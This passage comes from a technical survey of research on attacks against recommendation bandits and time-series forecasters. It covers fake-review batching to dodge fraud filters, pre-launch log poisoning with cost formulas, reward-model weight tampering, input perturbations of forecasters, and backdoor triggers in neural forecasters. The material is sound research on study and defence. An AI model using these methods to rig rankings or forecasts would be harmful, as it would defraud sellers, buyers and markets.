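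A thousand bad reviews at once might trigger a fraud filter, so Zeng, He and colleagues also describe a version of the attack that limits the size of each batch and leaves a gap between batches, short enough that the rival's score cannot recover. The attacker can also mix in some better ratings to make the fakes look natural, but then needs more fakes. The proof for small batches requires the first batch to put the rival behind. Ten ratings of zero lower the average of a rival with 346 records only from 0.80 to 0.78, so an attacker with very small batches may have little freedom to space them out.

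The researchers tested both versions on UCB over a million rounds, using ten films from the MovieLens dataset and, in the second version, batches of at most ten. Both made UCB pick the least popular film in 99.68 per cent of rounds. The waiting period accounts for nearly all the other rounds, since 346 picks for each of the nine rival films take up about 3,100 rounds. When the researchers added the same number of fake records at random times, UCB picked the least popular film in 0.02 per cent of rounds, probably because most of the fakes arrived after the popular films had collected many genuine ratings.

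Against Thompson sampling, the attack reached 99.99 per cent with an average of about 18 fake records. That test used simulated rewards with a noise level of 0.05, but clicks can have a noise level of up to 0.5.

The attacker has to know the bandit's counts and averages to time the batches, and the target's average reward must be clearly above the minimum possible reward. In the example above, if the benchmark were 0.02 instead of 0.2, each rival would need about 13,500 fake records. If it were 0 or less, no number would be enough. The main theorem assumes a much larger margin. With the settings of the MovieLens test, the target's average would have to be at least 5.7 above the minimum, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. Zeng, He and colleagues say that in practice the benchmark only has to exceed the minimum at the time the attacker adds the records.

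The analysis also assumes that the bandit gets genuine feedback only on the arms it picks. But shoppers also review products they found on their own. If these reviews keep arriving for the rivals at a steady rate, they dilute the fake ones, and the number of fakes the attacker needs may grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Adding records only before launch

Many bandits get a warm start from a log of past interactions, so they don't have to learn everything from new visitors. In *Beyond Reward Suppression* (October 2026), Zeng, Poon and colleagues study an attacker who can add valid records to this log but loses all access once the bandit goes live. The attacker has read the genuine log and knows the algorithm, the range of rewards and the total number of rounds. The attacker wants UCB to pick the target in every round after launch, and the attack is measured by the number of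 fake records it uses.

The attacker can add fake records that show high rewards for the target or low rewards for its rivals. High rewards for the target improve its position against every rival at once, but genuine feedback dilutes their effect, because a successful attack makes the bandit pick the target all the time. Low rewards for a rival keep their effect, because a rival that the bandit never picks gets no new feedback. But the attacker has to add separate fake records for each rival.

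The trade-off is clearest when the target's true average reward is at the minimum. Suppose the attacker wants to keep the target's average at least $\rho$ above the minimum until round $T$. Let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest permitted rewards. By round $T$, the target has about $T$ genuine ratings, so the attacker needs to add about $T\rho/R$ fake top ratings.

The target's own bonus is tiny by then, so its score is about $\rho$ above the minimum. A rival's average can't go below the minimum, so its bonus must be no larger than $\rho$:

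$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{N}}\le\rho,\qquad\text{which requires}\qquad N\ge\frac{9\sigma^2\log T}{\rho^2}.$$

If the genuine log is small, the attacker has to supply nearly all of these records for each of the $K-1$ rivals. The total cost is therefore approximately

$$C(\rho)=\underbrace{\frac{T\rho}{R}}_{\text{praise}}+\underbrace{\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}}_{\text{criticism}}.$$

Raising $\rho$ by 1 per cent adds 1 per cent to the cost of praise and saves about 2 per cent of the cost of criticism. At the cheapest $\rho$ these amounts are equal, so the attacker spends twice as much on praise as on criticism. Setting the derivative to zero gives the same result:

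$$\frac{T}{R}=\frac{18\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^3}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{T\rho}{R}=2\cdot\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}.$$

Two thirds of the fake records therefore go to the target. Substituting the best $\rho$ into the total gives

$$C_{\min}=3\left(\frac{3\sigma T}{2R}\right)^{2/3}\big((K-1)\log T\big)^{1/3},$$

which grows as $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$. Zeng, Poon and colleagues prove that, for large $T$, no attack with the same aim can do noticeably better, and that any attack as cheap must also spend about two thirds on the target.

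This cost is sublinear but can still be large. The table applies the formula to 10 arms, a noise level of 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1.

| Rounds | Fake records | Praise for the target | Criticism of each rival | Fakes as a share of rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 124,000 | 82,000 | 4,600 | 12% |
| 100 million | 2.9 million | 2.0 million | 109,000 | 2.9% |
| 10 billion | 68 million | 45 million | 2.5 million | 0.7% |

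The Facebook groups that He, Hollenbeck and colleagues watched together had about 13,000 requests a day. Over a million rounds, the praise for this one target would equal about six days of those requests, which covered all products. Automated clicks would be easier to produce on this scale, as long as the site did not filter them out.

### Targets well above the minimum

The attacker needs far fewer fake records if the target is good enough to stay ahead without praise. Zeng, Poon and colleagues show that when the target is above the minimum by a fixed amount, the number of fake records grows only as $K\log T$, and nearly all of them are criticism. In the case with a million rounds, the boundary between the two regimes is about 0.08, the best value of $\rho$. An article with a click rate of 3 per cent is below that boundary, so the attacker would have to add praise.

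To use the attack that needs fewer fake records, the attacker must also have evidence that the target is good. The attacker calculates a cautious lower limit for the target's average from the genuine log, and the number of fake records needed depends on how far this limit is above the minimum. With five genuine records, the error margin is so wide that the limit is always 0, even for an excellent target.

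Suppose instead that the log holds 1,000 genuine records of the target with an average of 0.7. The lower limit is then about 0.5. If each rival has five genuine records with an average of 0.8, the formula gives about 1,200 fake records in total, a hundredth of the number in the table. If each rival has 1,000 genuine records, the attacker needs about 9,800 fake ones to outweigh them.

Zeng, Poon and colleagues compare their result to the Amazon sellers' preference for praise, but the comparison is loose. Many products in the Amazon studies already had high average ratings. For such products, the attack that needs the fewest fake records in the model would consist almost entirely of criticism. The cost of buying a competitor's product explains the sellers' behaviour better, but the model leaves it out by assigning the same cost to every fake record.

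The split also depends on how the bandit explores. Against Thompson sampling, the attacker again uses two thirds of the fake records to praise the target, but against epsilon-greedy, only half. Fake criticism of the rivals cannot stop epsilon-greedy from exploring at random, so the attacker only needs enough of it to outweigh any good rewards the rivals earn in those rounds. That amount falls as $1/\rho$ instead of $1/\rho^2$, which makes an even split between praise and criticism optimal.

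With 10 arms, a million rounds and an exploration probability of $10/t$ in round $t$, the attack on epsilon-greedy needs about 31,000 fake records, a quarter as many as the attack on UCB. In attacks that continue while the bandit runs, UCB was easier to steer than epsilon-greedy. However, the epsilon-greedy attack still allows the bandit to pick rival arms at random, and its analysis assumes that the attacker wrote the entire log.

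### The MovieLens test

To test the attack on UCB, Zeng, Poon and colleagues counted MovieLens ratings of four stars or more as 1 and the rest as 0. The target was the film *Glitter*, which had 11 positive ratings out of 669, or 1.6 per cent. The bandit's other options were the films with the most ratings, and the log held five genuine records for each film.

UCB picked *Glitter* in every round after launch, in every run and for every number of rounds and rivals the researchers tried. As the number of rounds increased, the total cost approached the value from the formula and the target's share approached two thirds.

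For comparison, an online attack set a rival film's reward to 0 whenever the bandit picked it. Over a million rounds, UCB still picked rival films nearly half the time, so the attacker had to intervene nearly 500,000 times. When the target is almost as bad as possible, adding fake praise and criticism once before launch can therefore take less tampering than changing rivals' rewards while the bandit runs.

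These results apply to a bandit that treats every record in its log as genuine. Zeng, Poon and colleagues leave open how well a site could protect itself by auditing old records or giving them less weight. A larger genuine log makes averages harder to shift, but it also shrinks the rivals' bonuses, which can reduce the attacker's work. Both papers on fake records study bandits that ignore context. In a contextual bandit, the attacker would have to make the target look best for many kinds of visitor, and each fake account would need a plausible context.

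### Changing the model that scores the records

In the study by Hosseini and colleagues, the attacker also acts once, before the bandit starts, but alters the reward model that scores stored images instead of adding records. Changing the model's weights can affect the reward of every image, whereas a fake review affects the average of one arm. Because the bandit runs only on the stored images, no genuine feedback arrives later to dilute the attack. A search for fake records would find nothing, because all the images are genuine.

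Hosseini and colleagues tested this on five image generators, using 30 prompts and 100 images per generator for each prompt. To stop the bandit from picking the best generator, they attacked two public reward models, one that scores how well an image matches its prompt and one that scores its aesthetic quality. For about 80 per cent of prompts, the attack succeeded between 90 and 100 per cent of the time, although the researchers changed only a small subset of each model's weights.

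They made the calculation faster by simulating the bandit step by step. Whenever the best generator was about to win, they added a constraint to prevent this and recalculated the weights. The number of constraints grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so this took far less time than planning every round in advance.

Hosseini and colleagues consider their attacker more realistic than one who alters rewards during the run, because theirs needs no access to the bandit's environment. Public weights also let the attacker calculate the necessary change. But the attacker still has to get the developer to use the altered copy and know which stored images the developer will run it on.

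## How can altered inputs steer a forecaster whose model is fixed?

A forecaster with a fixed model still calculates its forecasts from the values it receives. Alfeld and colleagues study an attacker who alters those values to pull the forecasts towards a target series. The model stays the same, whereas in the attacks on bandits, false data change what the algorithm learns. The researchers compare this deployment-time attack to rewording a spam message to get it past an already trained filter.

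### Forecasts as weighted sums of the inputs

The shop in the earlier example forecasts demand with a weight of 0.5 on the previous day and −0.6 on the day before that. Let $m$ be Monday's value and $n$ Tuesday's. Putting each forecast into the next one gives

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Wednesday} &= -0.6\,m + 0.5\,n,\\ \text{Thursday} &= 0.5\,(-0.6\,m+0.5\,n)-0.6\,n = -0.3\,m-0.35\,n,\\ \text{Friday} &= 0.5\,(-0.3\,m-0.35\,n)-0.6\,(-0.6\,m+0.5\,n) = 0.21\,m-0.475\,n.\end{aligned}$$

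Every forecast is a weighted sum of the two observed values, because each step of the recursion only multiplies earlier values by fixed weights and adds the results. An attacker can therefore read off what a false input will do. Suppose someone moves one unit of recorded demand from Tuesday to Monday:

| Day | True inputs | Altered inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 1 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 |
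| Wednesday (forecast) | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Thursday (forecast) | −1 | −0.95 |
| Friday (forecast) | −0.74 | −0.055 |

Friday's forecast rises almost to the usual level, although total demand over the two days is unchanged. As a side effect, Wednesday's forecast falls by 1.1.

In general, let the vector $x$ hold the last $d$ values and let $M$ be the matrix of weights, with one row for each of the $h$ days in the forecast. The forecasts are $Mx$. If the attacker adds $\delta$ to the inputs, they become $M(x+\delta)$. The attacker wants them close to a target series $t$ and so minimises

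$$\big(M(x+\delta)-t\big)^\top W\,\big(M(x+\delta)-t\big),$$

where $W$ sets how much each day matters. An attacker interested only in Friday gives the other days a weight of zero. The expression is quadratic in $\delta$ and convex, so with linear limits on $\delta$ this is a quadratic program, like the one for falsifying a news site's log.

The attacker has to know the weights, but published forecasts can reveal them. Alfeld and colleagues point out that someone who sees the shop's three forecasts, and knows Tuesday's value and the order of the model, can work out both weights. Thursday's forecast gives the equation $-1 = 0.4\,\phi_1 + 2\,\phi_2$ and Friday's gives $-0.74 = -\phi_1 + 0.4\,\phi_2$. The only solution is $\phi_1 = 0.5$ and $\phi_2 = -0.6$.

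### Three attackers with different limits

Without limits, the attacker could enter whatever inputs produce the best forecast. Alfeld and colleagues describe three more realistic cases:

- A website forecasts its traffic to decide where to place advertisements. The attacker controls a botnet, a network of infected computers, which can make up to $\beta$ false visits a day but cannot remove genuine ones. The limit is $0\le\delta_i\le\beta$ for each day.
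- A trader in natural gas futures gains when the other party to a contract forecasts badly. The trader holds a stock of the commodity and can use it to inflate past figures, but not to deflate them. The limits are $\delta_i\ge 0$ and $\sum_i\delta_i\le\beta$.
- A paper mill buys electricity on a wholesale market where others forecast demand. It can use more power by turning on heaters or less by making less paper, and both cost money. Alfeld and colleagues approximate this with a quadratic cost, $\lambda\,\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ sets the relative cost of changing each day.

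The third case needs no optimisation software, because the best attack has a formula:

$$\delta = \left(M^\top WM+\lambda H\right)^{-1}M^\top W\,(t-Mx).$$

The limits lead to different attacks even when the goal is the same. Suppose each attacker targets the shop's model and wants to lower Thursday's forecast from −1 to −2, whatever happens on the other days.

| Attacker | Limit | Monday | Tuesday | Thursday's forecast |
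| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botnet owner | At most 1 a day | +1 | +1 | −1.65 |
| Commodity holder | At most 1 in total | 0 | +1 | −1.35 |
| Paper mill | Cost of 0.1 × sum of squares | +0.96 | +1.12 | −1.68 |

The commodity holder uses the whole budget to change Tuesday's value, which has the larger influence on Thursday's forecast. The mill spreads its changes over both days because the quadratic penalty for one large change would be high.

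The botnet owner and the commodity holder can lower a forecast by raising inputs because some weights are negative. But they cannot raise Thursday's forecast, since both of its weights are negative and they cannot reduce an input.

### Targets that no inputs can produce

Even an attacker with no limits cannot achieve some targets. Alfeld and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants the shop's forecasts for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday to be 1, 10 and 10. The model calculates Friday's forecast from the other two, so if those are 1 and 10, Friday's must be $0.5\times10-0.6\times1=4.4$. The attacker can choose any two of the three forecasts, and the model then determines the third.

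The closest series the model can produce, by the sum of squared differences, is about −1.1, 11.7 and 6.5. To get it, the attacker would have to enter about −15 for Monday and −20 for Tuesday instead of the true values, 1 and 2. A target that is reachable in theory can therefore require inputs that anyone would notice.

An attacker has less control over a longer forecast, because a model of order $d$ has only $d$ inputs to alter, however many days the forecast covers. In a stable model, their influence also fades over time. With the shop's weights, it shrinks by an average of about 23 per cent a day, so even a large false input has little effect by the end of a two-week forecast.

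### Simulations and natural gas prices

Alfeld and colleagues compared the optimal attack with two simpler ones. The random attacker tried 100 sets of changes and kept the best. The greedy attacker first chose the best change to the most recent value, then to the one before it, and so on. The models had order 5 and forecast seven days, and the attacker could move each input by up to a third in either direction.

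In the first test, with four models and 1,000 random targets for each, the optimal attack's advantage varied by model, and the researchers were unsure whether the attacker gained much from it. In the second, with 1,000 models and one target each, the optimal attack was clearly better than the greedy and random attacks. The greedy attack was only slightly better than the random one.

They then fitted a model of order 5 to US natural gas prices from 2014 and forecast ten days ahead. One attacker wanted the forecast to peak at 0.15 above the average on the fifth and tenth days, and the other wanted dips of the same size. Both gave the other eight days a tenth of the weight. The attackers could only raise past prices, by a total of at most 0.1.

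The first attacker came close to both peaks. The second produced the dip on the tenth day but not the one on the fifth, because of the limits on the changes. The model could have produced that dip, since the closest reachable series included it. Most likely, lowering the fifth day's forecast required reducing some inputs, as with Thursday in the shop example.

In another test on the gas prices, Alfeld and colleagues let the attacker move each input up or down and varied the limit on the size of the change. The greedy attack came close to the optimal one even when the limit was loose, and came closer as the limit tightened. This suggests that an attacker may not need much mathematics to manipulate a single forecast effectively.

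### An attacker who acts before the future is known

The attackers above see all the inputs before changing any. This is realistic for someone who falsifies old accounts, but the paper mill must choose today's electricity use without knowing tomorrow's demand. Its extra consumption is also real, so the forecaster's records are accurate, with no falsified values to correct.

Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, study this kind of attacker. On each day $t$, the attacker adds a push $u_t$ to the quantity that the forecaster observes:

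$$z_{t+1} = a_0 + a_1z_t+\dots+a_dz_{t-d+1}+u_t+w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is random noise. Each push affects the next value and, through the weights $a_i$, later values as well. The forecaster uses a fixed linear model whose weights may differ from the true ones. A new forecast goes out every day, so the attacker has a series of forecasts to influence.

To write this compactly, let $s_t=(1,z_t,\dots,z_{t-d+1})^\top$. Then $s_{t+1}=As_t+B(u_t+w_t)$, where $A$ contains the true weights and $B$ adds the push to the newest value. The forecast for the next day is $c^\top s_t$, where $c$ contains the forecaster's weights. If the attacker wants this forecast to be $\tau_t$, the problem is to minimise

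$$\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(c^\top s_t-\tau_t\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}u_t^2\right].$$

Control engineers solve problems of this form with the linear quadratic regulator, a method for keeping a system near a desired path using small control inputs. It works out a rule for each decision, starting from the last, then applies the rules in order from the first.

For example, a quantity might start at 0 and halve each day, apart from an attacker's pushes. The forecaster's model is this halving rule, so it always predicts half of today's value. The attacker wants two successive forecasts to be 1 and can push the quantity once before each, with a penalty of $\lambda=0.25$ times the square of each push.

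1. The attacker starts with the second push. If the quantity is $z_1$ by then, the second forecast will be $0.5\,(0.5\,z_1+u_1)$. Minimising its squared error plus the cost of the push gives the rule $u_1 = 1-0.25\,z_1$.
2. Under this rule, the remaining cost is $0.5\,(1-0.25\,z_1)^2$. This is the price of leaving the quantity at $z_1$.
3. The attacker adds that price to the cost of the first round and finds the best first push, which is about 1.18. Without it, the best push would be 1. Pushing harder at first pays off because half of the push is still there the next day.
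4. The attacker now acts. If $z_1$ turns out to be 1.18, the rule gives a second push of about 0.71. If noise has raised it to 1.6, the rule gives 0.6.

The last step is the feedback: the attacker fixes the rules in advance but chooses each push only after seeing the current value. In the general case, the price of leaving the system in state $s$ on day $t$ is a quadratic function, $s^\top P_ts+q_t^\top s$ plus a constant. The attacker sets $P_T=0$ and $q_T=0$ and calculates backwards:

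$$P_t = cc^\top + A^\top P_{t+1}A-\frac{A^\top P_{t+1}BB^\top P_{t+1}A}{\lambda+B^\top P_{t+1}B},$$

$$q_t = -2\tau_tc+A^\top q_{t+1}-\frac{A^\top P_{t+1}BB^\top q_{t+1}}{\lambda+B^\top P_{t+1}B}.$$

In the equation for $P_t$, the first term comes from the error of today's forecast, the second carries later costs back by one day, and the third subtracts what the attacker can save by pushing. The feedback rule is

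$$u_t=-\frac{B^\top q_{t+1}+2B^\top P_{t+1}As_t}{2\left(\lambda+B^\top P_{t+1}B\right)}.$$

The noise has mean zero, so it raises the expected cost but does not change the rule. The final push is always zero because it could only affect forecasts that the attacker does not care about. By changing the weights in the cost, the attacker can use the same method to target every forecast about one particular day, or all forecasts at once.

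### Why the greedy attack backfires

Chen and Zhu compared this attack with a greedy one that considers only the next forecast and the cost of the current push. The true series swung around zero, and the attacker wanted the forecasts to swing half as widely. Over 50 trials of 15 days, the mean costs, which include both the forecasts' distance from the target and the pushes, were:

| Attack | Mean cost |
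| --- | --- |
| None | 133.9 |
| Optimal | 11.5 |
| Greedy | 1,492 |

The greedy attacker did about eleven times worse than someone who did nothing, because of the forecaster's weights, which were 0.41 on the latest value and −0.29 and −0.68 on the two before it. To raise the next forecast by 1, the attacker has to raise the latest value by about 2.4. Two days later, that increase has a weight of −0.68 and lowers the forecast by about 1.7. The greedy attacker then makes a larger change to cancel this effect, which causes a larger problem two days after that. The swings of the series in this test grow by about 22 per cent a day under the greedy rule, compared with less than 2 per cent a day without an attack.

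The greedy attacker in the gas price test did not have this problem because it had only one forecast to change. When a forecaster issues a new forecast every day, it reuses each altered value in later forecasts, with a different weight each time.

A greedy attack works almost as well as one that plans ahead when the forecaster's weights are small and positive. Chen and Zhu also simulated quarterly growth in US output, using a nonlinear model that earlier researchers had fitted to data from 1947 to 1991. The forecaster's weights were 0.33 and 0.13, and the attacker wanted all forecasts of growth in the tenth quarter to be close to 1 per cent. Because the true series was nonlinear, the attacker used a linear approximation to plan five quarters ahead, carried out only the first push and then planned again. This reduced the mean cost by 56 per cent compared with no attack, while the greedy attack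 reduced it by 53 per cent. The test shows how the method handles a nonlinear series, but the attack is unrealistic because nobody can adjust a country's output at will.

In a third simulation, the attacker knew neither how the series behaved nor how the forecaster worked. The attacker watched for 17 rounds, then fitted linear models of both to the most recent data and refitted them before each alteration. Over 100 trials of 50 rounds, the mean cost was 4.20, compared with 1.43 for an attacker with full knowledge. In the trial that Chen and Zhu plot, the forecasts were erratic for about five rounds after the attack began and then stayed near the target. An attacker can therefore steer the forecasts without inside knowledge, but has to watch first and may cause a noticeable disturbance when the attack starts.

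### Neural networks and foundation models

Many forecasters now use neural networks, including foundation models, which developers train on large collections of series so that they can forecast new ones without further training. Altered inputs can steer these models too, but the attacker can no longer calculate the best attack exactly, and the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) has the closest link to the linear case. It covers SpaceTime, a neural network that carries a summary of the past from step to step. If the network's nonlinear parts do nothing, the forecasts are again a matrix times the inputs. The most damaging change of a given size is then the matrix's leading singular vector, the direction it stretches most. For the shop, this means raising Monday by 0.64 for every 0.77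 taken off Tuesday, so moving a unit of demand from Tuesday to Monday is close to the worst case. The paper also shows that if the recursion is unstable, the possible damage can grow exponentially with the length of the forecast, whereas in the shop's stable model it fades.

The full network is still roughly linear for small changes, which allows an attack without access to the model. The attacker multiplies all the inputs by the same factor, chosen to keep the forecast error just below the level that sets off an alarm. On a series of US births, this raised the mean error from 379 to 922, while an attack that used the model's gradients hardly changed it. But calculating the factor requires the true future values, which a real attacker would have to estimate. Anand and Pappas measure only how much the error grows and leave steering towards a chosen forecast to later work.

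In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested steering on six foundation models. They made each target by flipping or rescaling the model's own forecast, adding a steady drift to it or shifting a few of its points. The attacks moved the forecasts towards these targets, and changes to the overall shape were easier to impose than changes to a few points. The most recent inputs usually had the most influence.

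Attacks that aimed only to increase the error varied widely in their effect. An attacker with access to the model's gradients raised the error of Google's TimesFM on solar power data to about 50 times its original level. For UniTS, a model trained on several kinds of task, the error rose by between 6 and 146 per cent across eight datasets. These averages include results under loose limits that let the attacker change every input.

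A model that resists one attack may not resist another. TimeMoE, which switches between sub-networks, resisted the gradient attack well, but on all eight datasets its error rose more under an attack that only queried the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the switching disrupts the gradients. For a linear model, the quadratic program finds the best possible attack, so if it fails, no attack can reach the target. A failed gradient attack is much weaker evidence of this. Accurate models are not necessarily robust either. In *TS-Fault* (2026), which tests forecasters on data with faults that no attacker caused, three foundation models were among the most accurate of 21 on clean data but had the largest relative increases in error.

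Attackers who can only query a forecaster have had mixed success. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker could change each input by 2 per cent of the dataset's mean and tried to make the forecast resemble random noise. GPT-4's mean squared error in forecasting Istanbul traffic rose from 0.805 to 1.417, while random changes of the same size raised it only to 0.883. But the error of TimeGPT, a commercial forecasting model, rose only from 0.059 to 0.060 on electricity transformer data. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same attack to electricity forecasting, where the attacker controls some of the smart meters that supply the inputs.

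Many tests on neural forecasters also let the attacker change the same reading differently for each forecast, which is impossible in practice. If a forecaster takes the last 96 hourly readings as input, each reading is used in up to 96 successive forecasts. A standard attack calculates the best changes for each forecast separately, so it may raise Tuesday's noon reading for one forecast and lower it for the next. A real attacker has to choose one false value, which stays in the series as the pushes do in Chen and Zhu's model.

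*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) imposes this restriction. Its attack adds up each value's effects on all the forecasts that use it, then chooses a single change of at most 10 per cent. On electricity transformer data, the attack raised the mean squared error by an average of 10.9 per cent across four neural networks, even with full access to them. Standard gradient attacks, which Su and colleagues adapted by picking one of the conflicting changes at random, raised it by about 5 to 6 per cent. These increases are far smaller than the fiftyfold increase for TimesFM, but the models and limits also differ, so the restriction alone does not explain the gap.

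An attacker on a live stream also has to choose when to act. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who sees only recent household electricity data and alters fewer than 10 per cent of the time steps. The error at those steps was up to 2.42 times as large as under an attack without selective timing. The attacker acts when the model's prediction interval is unusually wide. The paper describes this as a sign of confidence, although a wide interval normally means that the model is uncertain. The error at such moments might therefore have been high without any attack, so good timing may not explain the whole difference.

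## How does tampering with a training series change the forecasting model?

A model fitted to a falsified history makes bad forecasts even from accurate data, unlike a fixed forecaster that is given altered inputs. *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of attack on autoregressive models. In its example, a buyer fits a model to a company's past quarterly profits to estimate future ones. The owner wants a high price, so she moves profits between quarters until the buyer's model predicts growth. She may not have to falsify the accounts, because rescheduling sales or large purchases also moves profits and can be legal.

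The attacker in this work knows the whole series and how the buyer fits the model, and tries to pull the fitted weights towards a chosen set.

### From a series to a table

Least-squares software needs a table of examples, each with a target and the features that predict it. To fit a model of order $d$, the forecaster makes one row for every value that has $d$ values before it. A series of six values, $a$ to $f$, gives four rows for a model of order 2:

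| Row | Target | Previous value | Value before that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $c$ | $b$ | $a$ |
| 2 | $d$ | $c$ | $b$ |
| 3 | $e$ | $d$ | $c$ |
| 4 | $f$ | $e$ | $d$ |

Changing $c$ changes the target in row 1 and a feature in rows 2 and 3, while $a$ appears only once, as a feature, and $f$ only once, as a target. The table has 12 cells, but the attacker controls only six numbers and cannot change one copy of $c$ without changing the others. In a bandit's log, however, an attacker can falsify one reward without changing the rest of the data.

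### Why position matters

With order 1, the model has a single coefficient, which least squares calculates as

$$\hat\phi=\frac{\sum_t z_t z_{t-1}}{\sum_t z_{t-1}^2}.$$

The series 1, 1, 1, 1 gives three rows, each with target 1 and feature 1, so the coefficient is $3/3=1$ and the model predicts no change. Suppose an attacker raises one of the four values to 2:

| Series | Sum of products | Sum of squared features | Coefficient |
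| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 1, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 1, 1, 2, 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |

The changes are equally large, but only raising the last value makes the model predict growth. That value is used only as a target, so raising it adds a rise at the end of the series. Raising the third value adds a rise from 1 to 2 and then a fall from 2 to 1. The fall affects the fit more because least squares gives more weight to rows with large features.

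No other false value in third place would make the model predict growth. If the third value is $x$, the coefficient is $(1+2x)/(2+x^2)$, which equals 1 when $x=1$ and is lower for every other $x$. An attacker who wants the model to predict growth and can change only one value must therefore change the first or the last.

When the true value is 1, the correct forecast ten steps ahead is also 1, but a model with a coefficient of 1.33 forecasts about 17.8, and one with a coefficient of 0.83 forecasts 0.16.

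### The gradient method

Because altered values can appear in both the numerator and the denominator, the fitted weights are not a linear function of the series. The attacker therefore can't use a quadratic program, as in the attacks on logged rewards and on a fixed forecaster. Alfeld and colleagues search for a good attack in small steps instead. Let $v$ be the true series, $\delta$ the change, $\hat\theta$ the weights fitted to $v+\delta$, and $\theta^*$ the weights the attacker wants. The problem is

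$$\min_\delta\ \tfrac12\big\|\hat\theta(v+\delta)-\theta^*\big\|_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad \|\delta\|_2\le C,$$

where $C$ is the attacker's budget. The search starts from a small random change and repeats four steps:

1. Fit the model to the altered series, as the forecaster would.
2. Calculate how a small change to each value would affect the attacker's loss.
3. Change the series slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.
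4. If the total change is now over budget, scale it down to length $C$. This is the projection step.

The second step uses the chain rule. With $D$ for the table of targets and features, the gradient is

$$(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\cdot\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial D}\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial\delta}.$$

The last factor is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones that records which cells contain each value of the series. The middle factor describes how the fit responds to each cell. For least squares with features $X$ and targets $y$, small changes $dX$ and $dy$ shift the weights by

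$$d\hat\theta=(X^\top X)^{-1}\Big[X^\top\big(dy-dX\,\hat\theta\big)+dX^\top\big(y-X\hat\theta\big)\Big].$$

The first term compares the change in the targets with the change in the model's predictions. The second depends on the model's existing errors, so it is zero if the fit is perfect.

The model fits the series 1, 1, 1, 1 perfectly. Raising a target cell increases the coefficient at a rate of 1/3, and raising a feature cell reduces it at the same rate. Each of the two middle values fills one target cell and one feature cell, so its two effects cancel. The first value fills only a feature cell, so its rate is −1/3, and the last fills only a target cell, so its rate is +1/3. An attacker who wants growth and has a budget of 0.1 would lower the first value and raise the last by 0.07 each, which brings the coefficient to about 1.05.

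Alfeld and colleagues keep the two derivatives separate so that an attacker can adapt the method to other ways of preparing data. If the forecaster also adds a constant column to the table, for instance, the attacker multiplies by one more matrix. Earlier attacks on linear regression changed only the features or only the targets, so they could not handle a value that serves as both.

### How far a small budget moves the weights

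To test the attack, Alfeld and colleagues generated 100 series of 100 values from random order-7 models, which cover a week of daily data. For each series, they chose 150 sets of target weights at three distances from the weights fitted to the true data. The table gives the attacker's mean loss, which is half the squared distance to the target.

| Budget $C$ | Distance 1.294 | Distance 1.399 | Distance 1.514 |
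| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.837 | 0.979 | 1.146 |
| 0.25 | 0.393 | 0.573 | 0.722 |
| 0.5 | 0.369 | 0.545 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.502 | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.446 | 0.580 |

The smallest budget allows a change of 0.025 to each of the 100 values, while the random noise in each value has a standard deviation of 1. For the nearest targets, this budget cut the loss by more than half. A loss of 0.393 corresponds to a distance of about 0.89, so the attack covered roughly a third of the distance to the target.

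When changes are this small, doubling the budget should move the weights about twice as far, but in the experiment it barely helped. This is possibly because the search stopped once the loss had changed by less than 0.001 over ten steps, perhaps before it had made full use of a larger budget. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the loss rose for more distant targets. They doubt that the search got stuck in poor solutions, but have no other explanation. They measured only the weights, not how much the forecasts changed.

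### Backdoors in neural forecasters

Researchers have also poisoned the training data of neural forecasters. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a paper on threats to power grids, describes earlier work that altered past electricity loads, temperatures or both to spoil demand forecasts. Most of the recent attacks instead plant a backdoor, which makes the model forecast normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its inputs. The attacker therefore has to alter the training data and later the live inputs.

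BackTime, published in 2024, was the first backdoor attack on forecasters that predict many related series, or channels, at once. The channels might be the readings of several hundred traffic sensors. In the standard test, the model receives 12 time steps and forecasts the next 12. BackTime works as follows:

1. The attacker trains a substitute forecaster and picks moments at which its errors are large.
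2. In some of the channels, the attacker overwrites four time steps with a trigger. A second neural network designs the trigger from the recent values of related channels, so that it blends in.
3. The attacker overwrites the next seven steps with the target pattern, for example a sudden peak.
4. The victim trains a forecaster on the altered series and learns that the pattern follows the trigger.
5. Once the model is in use, the attacker writes a trigger into the latest inputs, and the model forecasts the peak.

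The victim learns the backdoor from ordinary training, because a forecaster trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of what followed similar inputs. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, express this as an equation. Let $Y_0$ be what would naturally have followed the trigger and $\Delta$ the attacker's change to it. An ideal forecaster trained on the poisoned data then satisfies

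$$\text{forecast after trigger}-\mathbf{E}[Y_0\mid\text{trigger}]=\mathbf{E}[\Delta\mid\text{trigger}],$$

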